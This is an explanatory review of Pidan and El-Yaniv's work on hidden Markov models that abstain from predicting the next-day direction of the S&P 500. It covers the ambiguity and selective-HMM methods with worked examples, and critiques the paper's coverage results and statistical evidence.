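# Pidan and El-Yaniv on selective prediction of financial trends with hidden Markov models

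## The prediction problem and the ideas behind the paper

In selective prediction, a model may abstain when an error is too likely. In *Selective Prediction of Financial Trends with Hidden Markov Models*, Pidan and El-Yaniv (2011) built models of this kind to predict whether a share index would rise or fall the next day. They used hidden Markov models (HMMs), in which the data depend on an unseen state that changes over time with fixed probabilities. They compared two methods of deciding when to abstain. The first abstains when two rival HMMs fit the recent past about equally well. The second uses the hidden states of a model, and abstains when the market seems to be in a state with a poor forecasting record. Both methods lowered the error rate on the remaining days, and the second lowered it more.

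At the close of trading, the predictor either makes no prediction or predicts whether the Standard and Poor's 500 index, which tracks about 500 large US companies, will close higher or lower tomorrow than it did today. Only the direction counts, so a rise of 0.1% and a rise of 4% are treated the same. A predictor that gets the small moves right and the large ones wrong can therefore have a low error rate and still lose money.

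Pidan and El-Yaniv wanted to study abstention for sequences in general, not just to forecast the index. Most earlier work on abstention dealt with ordinary classification, where each case is treated separately. They started with next-day trends because they saw them as a good representative of difficult sequential data. They cite a 2010 experiment by Rao and Hong in which an HMM reached just 51.72% accuracy from price data alone. The problem also suits abstention because a trader can usually choose not to trade on a given day.

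### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

When the output is a class, such as up or down, selective prediction goes by the name of selective classification, or classification with a reject option. A selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The function f is an ordinary classifier: given an input X, here the recent history of the index, it returns a class. The function g returns 1 or 0. Where g(X) = 1 the user receives the prediction f(X), and where g(X) = 0 the user receives nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out this definition along with the two measures of performance that Pidan and El-Yaniv adopted. With Y for the true class, coverage C and risk R are

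C = E[g(X)]

R = E[I(f(X) ≠ Y) · g(X)] / C

Here E is the average over the distribution that produces the cases, and I is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Coverage is the share of cases on which the model gives a prediction. The numerator of the risk formula is the share of all cases that the model accepts and gets wrong, and dividing it by C gives the error rate among the accepted cases. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's more general version, g can also lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of accepting a case, so some abstentions are random.

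If a model makes predictions on 40 of 100 trading days and 18 of those predictions are wrong, its coverage is 40/100 = 0.40 and its risk is (18/100)/0.40 = 0.45.

The risk excludes the other 60 days, but whether abstaining helped depends on how f would have done on them. If f would have been wrong on 31 of them, a model that predicted every day would have made 49 errors in 100 days, so abstaining cut the error rate from 0.49 to 0.45. If f would have been wrong on 27, its error rate on those days would also have been 0.45, and choosing the 40 days at random would have done as well on average. Forty predictions are also very few. Someone tossing a coin would make 18 or fewer errors about 32% of the time.

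If a model's rate of abstention can be adjusted, its risk can be plotted against its coverage to give a risk-coverage curve. At coverage 1, the risk is the model's ordinary error rate. A model with coverage 0 makes no predictions and therefore no errors, so a low risk means little unless the coverage is also known. Pidan and El-Yaniv consider a selective predictor useful if its risk keeps falling as its coverage falls. The lottery fails this test because its curve is flat.

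Users normally fix either risk or coverage and optimize the other. Pidan and El-Yaniv let the user set a rejection bound B, the largest share of cases the model may reject, and then seek the lowest risk with coverage of at least 1 − B. They traced their risk-coverage curves by training and testing a model at each of a series of bounds.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow gave the classical rule for which cases a model should reject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The model computes the probability of each class given the input. It predicts the most probable class if that probability is at least a set threshold, and otherwise rejects the case. With two classes, the larger probability is never under 0.5, so Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule with a threshold of at least one half. At a threshold of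 0.55, the model predicts "up" for a day with a 0.58 probability of a rise and makes no prediction for a day with a 0.52 probability.

The rule is optimal in that it has the lowest possible rejection rate for a given error rate, as Dalitz (2009) states in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. An exchange argument shows why. If another rule accepted the 0.52 day and rejected the 0.58 day, swapping the two would keep coverage the same and lower the expected number of errors by 0.06. A rule that leaves no such swap available must accept the most certain cases first, as a threshold does.

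The threshold can also come from costs. If a wrong prediction costs 100 and an abstention costs 45, predicting is worthwhile only when the probability of error is below 0.45, which again gives a threshold of 0.55. A user who cannot assign a cost to abstention may prefer to limit risk or coverage directly. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that all these versions of the problem lead to the same kind of strategy. The model predicts the class with the lowest expected loss and abstains when that loss is above a certain level, choosing at random, where necessary, when the loss is exactly at that level.

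Chow also found a relation between errors and rejections. Let t be the highest probability of error the rule tolerates (one minus the threshold), r(t) the share of cases it rejects, and e(t) the share of all cases it accepts and gets wrong. Raising t slightly lets in cases whose probability of error is almost exactly t. Errors therefore grow by t times the fall in rejections:

e′(t) = −t · r′(t)

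It follows that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking a single prediction against the truth.

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the class probabilities, but for the index a model has to estimate them from past prices. Fumera and colleagues (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. This weakness matters for Pidan and El-Yaniv's ambiguity model, which resembles Chow's rule but relies only on the fit of two rival HMMs, both estimated from data. Even if the probabilities were known, abstaining would help only if some days were more predictable than others. If the chance of a rise were 0.52 every day, the best possible curve would be flat.

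### Guarantees when the distribution is unknown

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a learner can guarantee without knowing the probabilities. Their 2010 paper treats the noise-free case, in which some rule in a given class F classifies everything correctly and the learner has to find it from m labelled examples. Their learner keeps every rule in F that fits all the examples and predicts only where these rules all agree. The correct rule is always among them, so the predictions are never wrong.

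The price is coverage, and for a finite class they could bound it. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is at least

1 − (1/m) · O(|F| + ln(1/δ))

where |F| is the number of rules in the class and O(·) hides a constant factor. The rejected share thus shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with zero risk can have higher coverage. Infinite classes are less kind. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, they found a distribution that forces any learner with guaranteed zero risk to reject everything.

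Such perfection is impossible with noisy data. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, which appeared at the same conference as the stock-market paper, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) therefore aimed only to match the performance of the best rule in the class on the cases the classifier accepts. The learner keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and again predicts only where they all agree. This achieves the goal with high probability, and under certain conditions on the noise and the class, the rejected region still shrinks as the sample grows.

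That strategy is computationally hard to carry out exactly, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated it with a "disbelief index". They retrain the classifier while forcing it to give a case the opposite label, and measure how much the training error rises. A small rise means that the data barely favour one label over the other, and they reject such cases first. On five of six medical data sets, this gave clearly better risk-coverage curves than the common practice of rejecting cases near the decision boundary. On the sixth, the two methods were indistinguishable.

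These guarantees do not carry over to the index. The proofs assume that the examples come independently from one fixed distribution, but daily prices form a sequence whose behaviour drifts over the years. A guarantee of matching the best available rule is also of little use if that rule barely beats chance. Pidan and El-Yaniv adopted the definitions but measured the corresponding curves on data instead of proving bounds on them.

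### Hidden Markov models and their use in finance

Suppose the market is in one of two states, "strong" or "weak". The index rises with probability 0.6 on a strong day and 0.4 on a weak day. From one day to the next, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer sees the rises and falls but never the state. Together with the probabilities of the two states on the first day, say 0.5 each, this defines a hidden Markov model (HMM). In general, an HMM consists of a set of states, a set of possible observations, starting probabilities, transition probabilities between states, and emission probabilities, which give the chance of each observation in each state.

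To forecast with this model, the forecaster updates the probability that the market is strong after each day's move. After one rise, the probability that the market was strong that day goes from 0.5 to 0.6. Allowing for a possible switch overnight, the probability that tomorrow is strong is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and the probability of another rise is 0.58 × 0.6 + 0.42 × 0.4 = 0.516. After a second rise, the probability of another rise is 0.528. It passes 0.55 only after eight rises in a row and never exceeds about 0.553, however long the run. So even in this toy market, where the forecaster knows every parameter, Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.55 would reject nearly every day.

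With real data the parameters are unknown, and three standard computations are used to estimate them and the hidden states. Given a model and a sequence of observations, the forward-backward procedure calculates the probability of the whole sequence and of each state on each day. It sweeps once forwards through the days and once backwards, which avoids listing every possible path of states (with two states and 20 days there are already more than a million). Baum-Welch training estimates the parameters. It starts from a guess, uses the forward-backward procedure to estimate how often the model visits each state and makes each transition, resets the parameters to match those estimates, and repeats until they settle. The result can depend on the initial guess because the procedure finds a local best fit, which may not be the best overall. The third computation finds the most likely state on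 a given day by picking the one with the highest probability. That state may not lie on the most likely path through all the days, which is found with the Viterbi algorithm.

Baum-Welch training fits the model's hidden states to the data without any definition of strong or weak markets, and the analyst interprets the states afterwards.

Hidden Markov models (HMMs) appealed to economists and computer scientists well before 2011 because markets seem to pass through phases. James Hamilton formalized this idea in a regime-switching model published in 1990, in which several hidden sources, or regimes, generate the series and a Markov chain governs the switches between them. In 1997 Shanming Shi and Andreas Weigend gave each hidden state its own neural network and used these "hidden Markov experts" to predict half-hourly and daily changes in the S&P 500. Yingjian Zhang's 2004 master's thesis applied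 HMMs to the same index, with mixtures of bell curves as the emission probabilities, and reported beating the index in five 400-day test periods between 1994 and 2002.

According to Pidan and El-Yaniv, both Shi and Weigend's experts and Zhang's model did notably well in cumulative profit. Cumulative profit is hard to translate into an error rate because it can depend heavily on a few large moves. A later study of the experts, Weigend and Shi's *Predicting Daily Probability Distributions of S&P500 Returns* (1998), is less encouraging about predicting direction. Using daily data from 1977 to 1997, they found that the hidden states corresponded to levels of volatility (how widely returns scatter around their average), which can help a forecaster anticipate a big move but not its direction. Their model forecast the full distribution of the next day's return better than its rivals did, but it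 predicted the average return no better than simpler models.

Abstaining by state requires states that differ in how predictable the direction of price changes is. States that differ in volatility may or may not differ in this way, and Pidan and El-Yaniv's main experiment used only the signs of past price changes, which carry no direct information about the size of moves. Earlier work also offered little guidance on when to abstain. In 2008, Bicego and colleagues had built an HMM classifier that rejected some price sequences, but they chose by hand, in advance, which kinds it would reject.

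## How to make a hidden Markov model abstain

### Two rival models

The ambiguity model starts from a set of past sequences of daily moves, each labelled with what the index did next. Pidan and El-Yaniv divide the set in two and train one HMM, λ+, on the "up" sequences and another, λ−, on the "down" sequences. For a new sequence O, they calculate its probability under each model and predict the direction of the model that gives the higher one. Bicego and colleagues' classifier worked in a similar way. To decide when to abstain, Pidan and El-Yaniv add a measure of confidence:

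conf(O) = |log P(O | λ+) − log P(O | λ−)| / T

T is the number of days in the sequence. Suppose a five-day sequence has a log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of its probability) of −3.30 under the up model and −3.50 under the down model. The prediction is "up", with a confidence of 0.20/5 = 0.04.

The user sets the threshold from the training data. With 2,000 sequences and a rejection bound B of 0.30, the user sorts the sequences by confidence and chooses a threshold that rejects the lowest 600. Coverage on new days can differ from the 70% coverage in training, especially if the market changes, so Pidan and El-Yaniv note that the user can re-estimate the threshold each time a new day's data arrive.

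Five days of rises and falls can form only 2⁵ = 32 patterns. The two trained models therefore amount to a table of 32 rows, each with a direction and a confidence. Moving the threshold adds or removes at least one whole pattern, or about 3% of days if all the patterns are equally common.

Under two conditions, this procedure is exactly Chow's rule, which rejects a case when its most probable class is not probable enough. Write Δ for the log-likelihood under λ+ minus the log-likelihood under λ−. If rises and falls are equally common overall, Bayes' rule gives

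P(up | O) = P(O | λ+) / (P(O | λ+) + P(O | λ−)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

In the example Δ is 0.20, so the probability of a rise is 0.55. In general, the more probable direction has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−T · conf(O))). If all sequences have the same length, this probability depends only on confidence and rises with it. Rejecting five-day sequences with a confidence below 0.04 is then the same as rejecting those whose more probable direction has a probability below 0.55.

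If sequences vary in length, ranking them by confidence no longer matches ranking them by probability. A 20-day sequence with a confidence of 0.04 has a |Δ| of 0.80, which makes its more probable direction 69% likely, but it ranks equally with the five-day sequence at 55%. Unequal class frequencies can even change the prediction. If the index rises on 53% of days, the correct calculation adds log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 to Δ. A sequence with a Δ of −0.05 then has about a 52% chance of being followed by a rise, but the ambiguity model predicts a fall because it compares only the likelihoods. This error is small in most applications, but it matters here because the entire advantage over chance may be a few percentage points.

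A deeper problem is that both likelihoods are estimates. In the example, errors of 0.10 in opposite directions would close the gap between the two models. Errors do no harm if they leave the predictions and the ranking of sequences unchanged, since the threshold only rejects the lowest-ranked sequences. But errors often differ between the classes. Fumera and colleagues illustrated this with two overlapping bell-shaped classes. In the overlap, the estimated probabilities were too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts some cases of the first class that it should reject, and rejects some of the second that it should accept. Moving it cannot correct both mistakes, but a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second can.

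They also tried separate thresholds for sorting 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of English farmland into five types, such as potatoes and bare soil. With both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can always do at least as well as one on the data used to set them, so the test probably overstates the gain. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) also found, in experiments on two-class problems, that Chow's rule was inappropriate when the probability estimates were unreliable.

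### Rejecting states by their record

The selective HMM (sHMM) relies less on the model's own probabilities because it rates each hidden state by how often predictions made in that state were wrong. It uses a single HMM trained on the whole series. For each day t and state i, the forward-backward procedure computes γ_t(i), the probability that the model was in state i on day t given the full training sequence.

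Each state first needs a label, the direction that the model will predict when it is in that state. Pidan and El-Yaniv add up γ_t(i) over all the days with an "up" label, do the same for "down", and give the state whichever label has the larger total. (The alternative is to fix the labels in advance and train the model with them.) With l_t for the true label of day t, L_i for the label of state i and T for the number of training days, the visit rate v(i) and state risk r(i) are

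v(i) = (1/T) · Σ γ_t(i), summed over all days

r(i) = (1/(T · v(i))) · Σ γ_t(i), summed over the days where l_t ≠ L_i

For example, a state might have probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 on four days labelled up, down, up and up. The probabilities sum to 2.0, so the state's visit rate is 2.0/4 = 0.50. The "up" days contribute 1.4 and the "down" day 0.6, so the state's label is "up" and its risk is 0.6/2.0 = 0.30. Because each state gets the label with the larger total, its risk cannot exceed 0.50 on the data that determined its label.

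The user then ranks the states from highest to lowest risk and rejects them in that order, stopping before the first state that would push the total visit rate above B. To make a forecast, the model finds the most likely current state. It abstains if that state was rejected and otherwise predicts the state's label. Pidan and El-Yaniv call this basic version the naive sHMM.

The two methods can disagree about the same day. An sHMM may assign nearly all the probability to one state and still abstain, because predictions made in that state have often been wrong. It may also make a prediction when two states with opposite labels are almost equally likely, if predictions made in the slightly likelier state have usually been right. Chow's rule would tend to reject such a day.

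### When the states are too large

An HMM with few states gives the user little control over coverage. Pidan and El-Yaniv describe a model whose riskiest state has a tiny visit rate and whose second-riskiest state has a visit rate just above the rejection bound B. The naive rule can reject only the first state, so it uses almost none of the permitted rejections.

The following invented model has the same problem:

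| State | Visit rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

State 1's risk of 0.52 is possible only if the user fixed the labels in advance or measured the risks on fresh data. Without abstention, the model's risk is the average of the state risks weighted by visit rate, or about 0.472. With B at 0.30, the naive rule rejects state 1 but not state 2, because their combined visit rate is 0.40. Coverage is then 95% and risk is 0.4455/0.95 = 0.469. Any B from 0.05 up to just under 0.40 gives the same result, so a user who would accept 61% coverage gets the same model as one who requires 95%.

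Keeping state 2 and rejecting state 3 instead would reach the bound exactly, but it would hardly help. Coverage would fall to 70% and risk would still be 0.469, because the model would reject better-than-average predictions and keep those of state 2, which are about as accurate as a coin toss.

#### Randomized linear interpolation

The simpler of Pidan and El-Yaniv's two remedies is to reject part of the next state at random. Let q be the riskiest state that the naive rule keeps. The model rejects a prediction made in q with probability

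p = (B − total visit rate of the rejected states) / v(q)

In the example, p = (0.30 − 0.05)/0.35 = 0.714, so the model rejects 0.25 of the 0.35 in state 2. This brings coverage to 70% and risk to 0.3205/0.70 = 0.458. The optimal strategy of Franc and colleagues has the same form, but it depends on the true expected loss of each case, while interpolation uses an estimated average for a whole state.

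The formula fixes only the expected rejection rate. In a year of 250 trading days, the model would be in state 2 on about 88 days and reject about 63 of them, give or take four. The model also cannot pick out the worst of those 88 days, so the 25 it keeps have the same expected error rate as the 63 it rejects.

#### Recursive refinement

The other remedy splits the state up. Pidan and El-Yaniv call a state heavy if its visit rate exceeds a set limit, and replace each heavy state with a small HMM of its own. Their training algorithm works as follows:

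1. Create a small HMM with random parameters to take the heavy state's place.
2. Connect it to the rest of the model. Divide each transition into the heavy state among the new states in proportion to their starting probabilities. Give every new state the heavy state's original probabilities of moving to each of the other states. Multiply the transitions inside the small HMM by the heavy state's probability of staying where it was.
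3. Give all the new states the heavy state's label. The heavy state remains in the records as their parent but no longer emits observations.
4. Re-estimate the new states' starting, transition and emission probabilities with a modified form of Baum-Welch training, updating the connections from step 2 on each round, until the parameters settle.

The algorithm then repeats these steps for any state that is still heavy, including new ones, which produces a tree of HMMs. The main change to Baum-Welch is in how it estimates the starting probabilities. In an ordinary HMM they depend only on the first day, but here the algorithm also counts every later day on which the model enters the small HMM from outside.

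For example, suppose a heavy state stays in place with probability 0.7 and moves to state X with probability 0.3, while X moves to the heavy state with probability 0.2. A small HMM with two states, a and b, replaces the heavy state. Its starting probabilities are 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and within it, a stays in a with probability 0.9 and moves to b with probability 0.1. After the rewiring, X moves to a with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and to b with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. From a, the model stays in a with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, moves to b with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and moves to X with probability 0.30. The probabilities of entering and leaving the pair are the same as those for the original heavy state.

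To find the current state in the finished tree, the model picks the most likely state of the original HMM, then the most likely state within that state's replacement, and so on until it reaches a state with no replacement. A parent's probability is the sum of its children's. Since children share their parent's label, the first choice determines the direction of the forecast, and the lower levels affect only whether the model abstains. Other researchers had already built hierarchical HMMs, mainly to model sequences with a layered structure, but Pidan and El-Yaniv use the hierarchy to split states that have large visit rates.

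Suppose refinement splits state 2 of the example into parts with visit rates of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 and risks of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.43, and leaves the other states as they were. The parts still average 0.50. The rule now rejects the part at 0.56, then state 1 at 0.52, then the part at 0.48, which adds up to exactly 0.30. The three rules compare as follows, with the model that never abstains as a baseline:

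| Rule | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 0.472 |
| Naive | 95% | 0.469 |
| Interpolation | 70% | 0.458 |
| Refinement | 70% | 0.448 |

Refinement beats interpolation here only because the parts differ in risk. If all three had a risk of 0.50, the result would be 0.458 again. The training algorithm isn't designed to produce such differences, since it fits the new states to the observations without regard to forecasting errors. Smaller states also leave fewer days for estimating each risk, and noise in those estimates can make parts with the same risk look different.

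Inherited labels can also make the model less accurate. A part with a risk of 0.56 would have a risk of 0.44 if the model predicted the opposite direction. With that label reversed, the rule would reject only state 1 and the part at 0.48, because also rejecting state 3 would exceed the bound. Coverage would be 85% and risk 0.446, so the model would make more predictions at a slightly lower error rate. Reversing the label might not help on real data, because the 0.56 could be due to chance.

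### Choices left to anyone rebuilding the method

Pidan and El-Yaniv define the state probabilities γ_t(i) on a whole observation sequence. This suits training, when all the days are in the past, but a live forecast can use only data up to the current day. Statisticians call a state probability "smoothed" if it uses later observations and "filtered" if it does not. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026), a study of stock-market prediction, warns that smoothed and filtered probabilities are not interchangeable.

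In the toy market of strong and weak days from the introduction to HMMs, the filtered probability that the first day was strong is 0.60 if the index rises that day. The smoothed probability also takes the second day's move into account, so it is 0.67 if the index rises again and 0.52 if it falls. A forecaster who used the smoothed probability to predict the second day's move would be relying on information that isn't available until after that move.

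The remedy is to end the sequence at the current day each time, because the two probabilities are equal on the last day of a sequence. The model's parameters must also come from earlier data. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* points out that even a filtered probability leaks information about the future if the parameters were fitted to the full test period.

In training, the visit rates and risks come from smoothed probabilities, but in live use the model chooses its state from filtered ones, which are less certain. *ASRI* (2026), which presents an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets, similarly recommends filtered probabilities for live use, with thresholds calibrated on smoothed past regimes. For an sHMM, it would be safer to compute the visit rates and risks from filtered probabilities too, so that they describe the states as the live model identifies them.

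Pidan and El-Yaniv also do not fully specify how labels align with observations. In their notation, d_t is the sign of p_(t+1) − p_t, where p_t is the closing price on day t, so d_t is known only at the close of day t + 1. The observation o_t is a short run of directions ending in d_t, and the model must predict its label l_t at time t − 1. If l_t is d_t, then o_t already contains the label. A state that emits only runs ending in a rise would be labeled "up" and have a risk of zero, which would not measure how accurate its forecasts are.

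Someone reimplementing the method can avoid this by predicting d_t only from observations up to o_(t−1), and by using the same pairing to estimate labels and risks. They can either label each state with the following day's direction or use the transition probabilities to move the state probabilities forward one day before choosing a state. The two approaches may give different labels and reject different days.

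Finally, a state's visit rate is its average probability across days, whereas each forecast depends only on the most likely state. Suppose one state has a probability of 0.6 every day and another has 0.4. Their visit rates are 0.6 and 0.4, but the second is never the most likely state, so rejecting it would reject no days, while rejecting the first would reject every day. Real cases will be less extreme, but the share of days rejected can still miss the bound even if the market does not change. Counting how often each state is the most likely would measure that share directly.

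## What the stock-index test found, and how strong the evidence is

### The design of the test

Pidan and El-Yaniv tested their methods on 3,000 daily returns of the S&P 500, from 27 January 1999 to 31 December 2010. In the main experiment, they used only the signs of the returns.

Pidan and El-Yaniv used a walk-forward test because the behaviour of the index drifts over time. They trained each model on 2,000 days (about eight years), tested it on the next 50, then moved both windows forward by 50 days and repeated this until the data ran out. This gave 20 test windows, or 1,000 test days. The *S&P 500* data set in quantspec, a package for the statistical language R, has 1,008 daily observations for 2007 to 2010, which puts the first test day in mid-January 2007. The test period includes the financial crisis of 2008 and the recovery that followed.

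The sHMMs had five states because Pidan and El-Yaniv hypothesized that a few states could represent basic market conditions, such as sideways markets and strong or weak trends in each direction. They did not tune the number of states. Each observation was a run of three daily directions, so there were eight possible observations. They picked the run length arbitrarily. For recursive refinement, they counted a state as heavy if its visit rate was above 0.1, and each replacement HMM also had five states.

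Pidan and El-Yaniv gave the ambiguity model an advantage by choosing its settings in hindsight, to try to overturn the result of a small preliminary experiment that had favoured the sHMMs. They searched all combinations of up to ten states and sequences of up to eight days, and chose two eight-state HMMs with five-day sequences. Such tuning normally inflates a model's results, but the ambiguity model still lost, so the tuning cannot explain the sHMMs' lead.

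Pidan and El-Yaniv repeated the test for every rejection bound from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At each bound they used what they call 30-fold cross-validation, with ten random restarts per fold because the result of Baum-Welch training depends on its starting guess. They averaged the error rate over the 30 folds.

### Error rates and coverage

Pidan and El-Yaniv cite a weak starting point, the HMM in Rao and Hong's technical report, which had an error rate of 48.28%. Distinguishing an edge that small from coin tossing at the usual 5% significance level would take more than 3,200 trading days, or nearly 13 years.

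Rao and Hong also tested support vector machines, which classify data by finding a boundary between classes. The trader Ernie Chan discussed their report on his blog in 2010. He put the classifiers' accuracy at 60% with ten technical indicators and 70% with a count of news articles added, and asked whether information from the future had leaked into the test. One of his readers reproduced part of the results, while another suspected that the inputs came from the same day as the outcome.

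In Pidan and El-Yaniv's test, the error rates of all four models fell steadily with the coverage bound. All three sHMMs made fewer errors than the ambiguity model over the whole range. The refined sHMM did best, followed by the interpolated one and then the naive one. The paper reports error rates only as curves on a plot whose axis runs from 0.40 to 0.50, so even the most selective models were wrong at least about 40% of the time.

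Coverage on the test days does have a table, and it differs from the bound the user asked for:

| Coverage bound | Ambiguity | Naive sHMM | Interpolated sHMM | Refined sHMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.633 | 0.491 | 0.526 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.199 | 0.094 | 0.131 |

With five states, the average visit rate is 0.2, so the naive sHMM hardly ever had a state with a visit rate low enough to reject when the user allowed only 10% rejections. With interpolation, coverage was always slightly below the bound, by about one percentage point at most. With refinement, it was always above the bound. The ambiguity model's coverage was furthest from its target at the strictest thresholds, where one set to accept 10% of days accepted nearly 17%.

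Pidan and El-Yaniv also tested two other methods of training HMMs, both of which made a prediction every day. One was the spectral algorithm of Hsu and colleagues, which estimates the model by matrix algebra instead of repeated guessing. The other was V-STACKS, by Siddiqi and colleagues, which adds states during training by splitting existing ones. The selective models could achieve lower error rates than either, but only by abstaining. The comparison doesn't show how well these two methods would do if they could also abstain.

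Pidan and El-Yaniv report very similar results from further experiments on the S&P 500 and gold, which used the size as well as the sign of price changes, but they omit the figures for lack of space. Gold would be a useful second case because different forces affect its price. However, they represented it by the exchange-traded fund GLD, which began trading only in November 2004 and had fewer than 2,000 days of prices by the end of 2010. The gold test therefore could not have used the same windows as the stock-index test.

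### Which model was better at abstaining?

The plot compares models at equal coverage bounds. A model that covers fewer days than its bound permits has an advantage over one that covers more, because it can discard more of its doubtful predictions.

This does not affect the naive sHMM's lead over the ambiguity model. At all nine bounds below 1, the naive sHMM made predictions on more days and still had a lower error rate. Its error rate fell as it became more selective, so reducing its coverage to match the ambiguity model's should have widened the gap.

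For the refined sHMM, the same argument works only down to a bound of 0.5. It covered 42.3% of days at 0.4, against the ambiguity model's 44.0%, and 13.1% at 0.1, against 16.8%, so some of its lead at those bounds may come from rejecting more days. The interpolated sHMM had lower coverage than the ambiguity model at bounds of 0.7 and below.

The sHMMs also did better at full coverage, where no model abstains, so their lead at lower coverage reflects better forecasts as well as any improvement in choosing when to abstain. One possible reason for the better forecasts is that the sHMMs base each prediction on more data. In 2,000 training days, each of the ambiguity model's 32 five-day patterns occurs about 62 times on average, so the observed share of rises after a pattern has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. An sHMM state with a visit rate of 0.2 is labeled from about 400 days,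 which gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

A fairer test of abstention would apply both rules to the same HMM, but Pidan and El-Yaniv did not run this comparison. One rule would reject days when the model gave a rise and a fall similar probabilities, and the other would reject days when the model was in a state with a poor record.

Pidan and El-Yaniv compared refinement with interpolation, starting both from a five-state HMM and using the same labelling method. Refinement had higher coverage at every bound and a lower error rate, which suggests that splitting heavy states found some real differences in risk. The naive sHMM is harder to compare with the refined one because it always covered more days. Comparing the naive model at a bound of 0.4 with the refined model at 0.5 would make coverage nearly equal, at 50.7% and 52.6%.

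### A thousand test days

The standard error of an error rate near one half is about √(0.25/n), where n is the number of predictions. For the refined sHMM, it is 1.6 points at a coverage bound of 0.9, where the model makes about 942 predictions, and 2.2 points at 0.5, with 526. At 0.1, the model makes only about 131 predictions in four years, so the standard error is 4.4 points. A 95% confidence interval would span about 17 points, which is wider than the plot's entire ten-point axis.

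The difference between two models' error rates carries the uncertainty of both. At the 0.1 bound, the ambiguity model makes about 168 predictions. If the two models make predictions on mostly different days, the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Where they make predictions on the same days, a paired test would be more sensitive, because it would count only the days on which one model was right and the other wrong.

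Averaging over 300 training runs, from thirty folds with ten random restarts each, reduces the effect of a lucky starting guess. The runs add no new market days, so any effect of a lucky four years remains.

Pidan and El-Yaniv also do not explain what the 30 folds were. Ordinary 30-fold cross-validation divides the data into 30 parts and tests on each after training on the other 29. Most of the models would then train on days that came after their test days, which a walk-forward test is designed to prevent. The folds cannot be the walk-forward windows either, because there are only 20 windows. Pidan and El-Yaniv may have repeated the whole walk-forward test 30 times.

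If so, the standard errors they calculated over the folds would mainly measure variation between training runs. Suppose the error rate at the 0.1 bound varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the mean would then be 2/√30, or about 0.4 points, less than a tenth of the 4.4 points that come from the small number of days. If different runs accepted different days, the average would draw on more than 131 days, and the true uncertainty would be somewhat under 4.4 points. It could not fall much below 1.6 points, the figure for all 1,000 days.

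The steady decline of the curves is better evidence than any single point, but it is easy to overrate. At a bound of 0.2, a model probably still accepts most of the days it accepts at 0.1, so neighbouring points tend to move together. All four curves also come from the same 1,000 days. If the refined sHMM had picked its 131 days at random, its error rate on them would typically have differed from its overall rate by about 4 points. The fall shown in the plot can be at most ten points, about two and a half times that difference.

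Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, gave the number of predictions beside each accuracy figure. Chen's walk-forward test used the last 800 days of data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and discarded predictions when the expected move was small. As more predictions were discarded, accuracy rose from 58.4% on 799 predictions to 61.9% on 420 and 72.7% on 154. It reached 100% on the five that remained, which Chen did not treat as a stable estimate. The rise to 72.7% is about four standard errors, so a small sample can be enough to detect a large effect.

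But Chen's task was easier than Pidan and El-Yaniv's. The models predicted whether the day's close would be above the previous close, and their inputs included the day's opening price, so part of the move had happened before the forecast.

### Always predicting a rise

Because the index rises on more days than it falls, predicting a rise every day is a harder standard to beat than a coin toss, which has an error rate of 50%. This rule needs no model and has full coverage. Pidan and El-Yaniv do not report how it would have done.

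Judging by yearly counts for S&P 500 futures, always predicting a rise would have been wrong about 46% of the time from 2007 to 2010. Coker's *S&P back of the envelope* (2013) reports that the futures rose on 52% of days in 2007, 50% in 2008, 56% in 2009 and 58% in 2010, an average of 54%. Futures can occasionally close in a different direction from the index, but these figures are consistent with counts for the index itself. Schaeffer's Research's *Indicator of the Week* (2015) counted equal numbers of rises and falls in 2008, plus one day with no change. Crestmont Research's *Stock Yo Yo* (2025) gives 52.3% up days for the 2000s and 53.7% for 1951 to 2024.

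On Pidan and El-Yaniv's plot, the rule of predicting "up" every day would be a horizontal line at about 0.46, slightly above the middle of the axis. Any model above the line had a higher error rate than this rule and made predictions on fewer days. An HMM with Rao and Hong's error rate of 48.28% would be above it. A falling curve can still show that abstention helps a particular model, but the model improves on the rule only where its curve is below 0.46.

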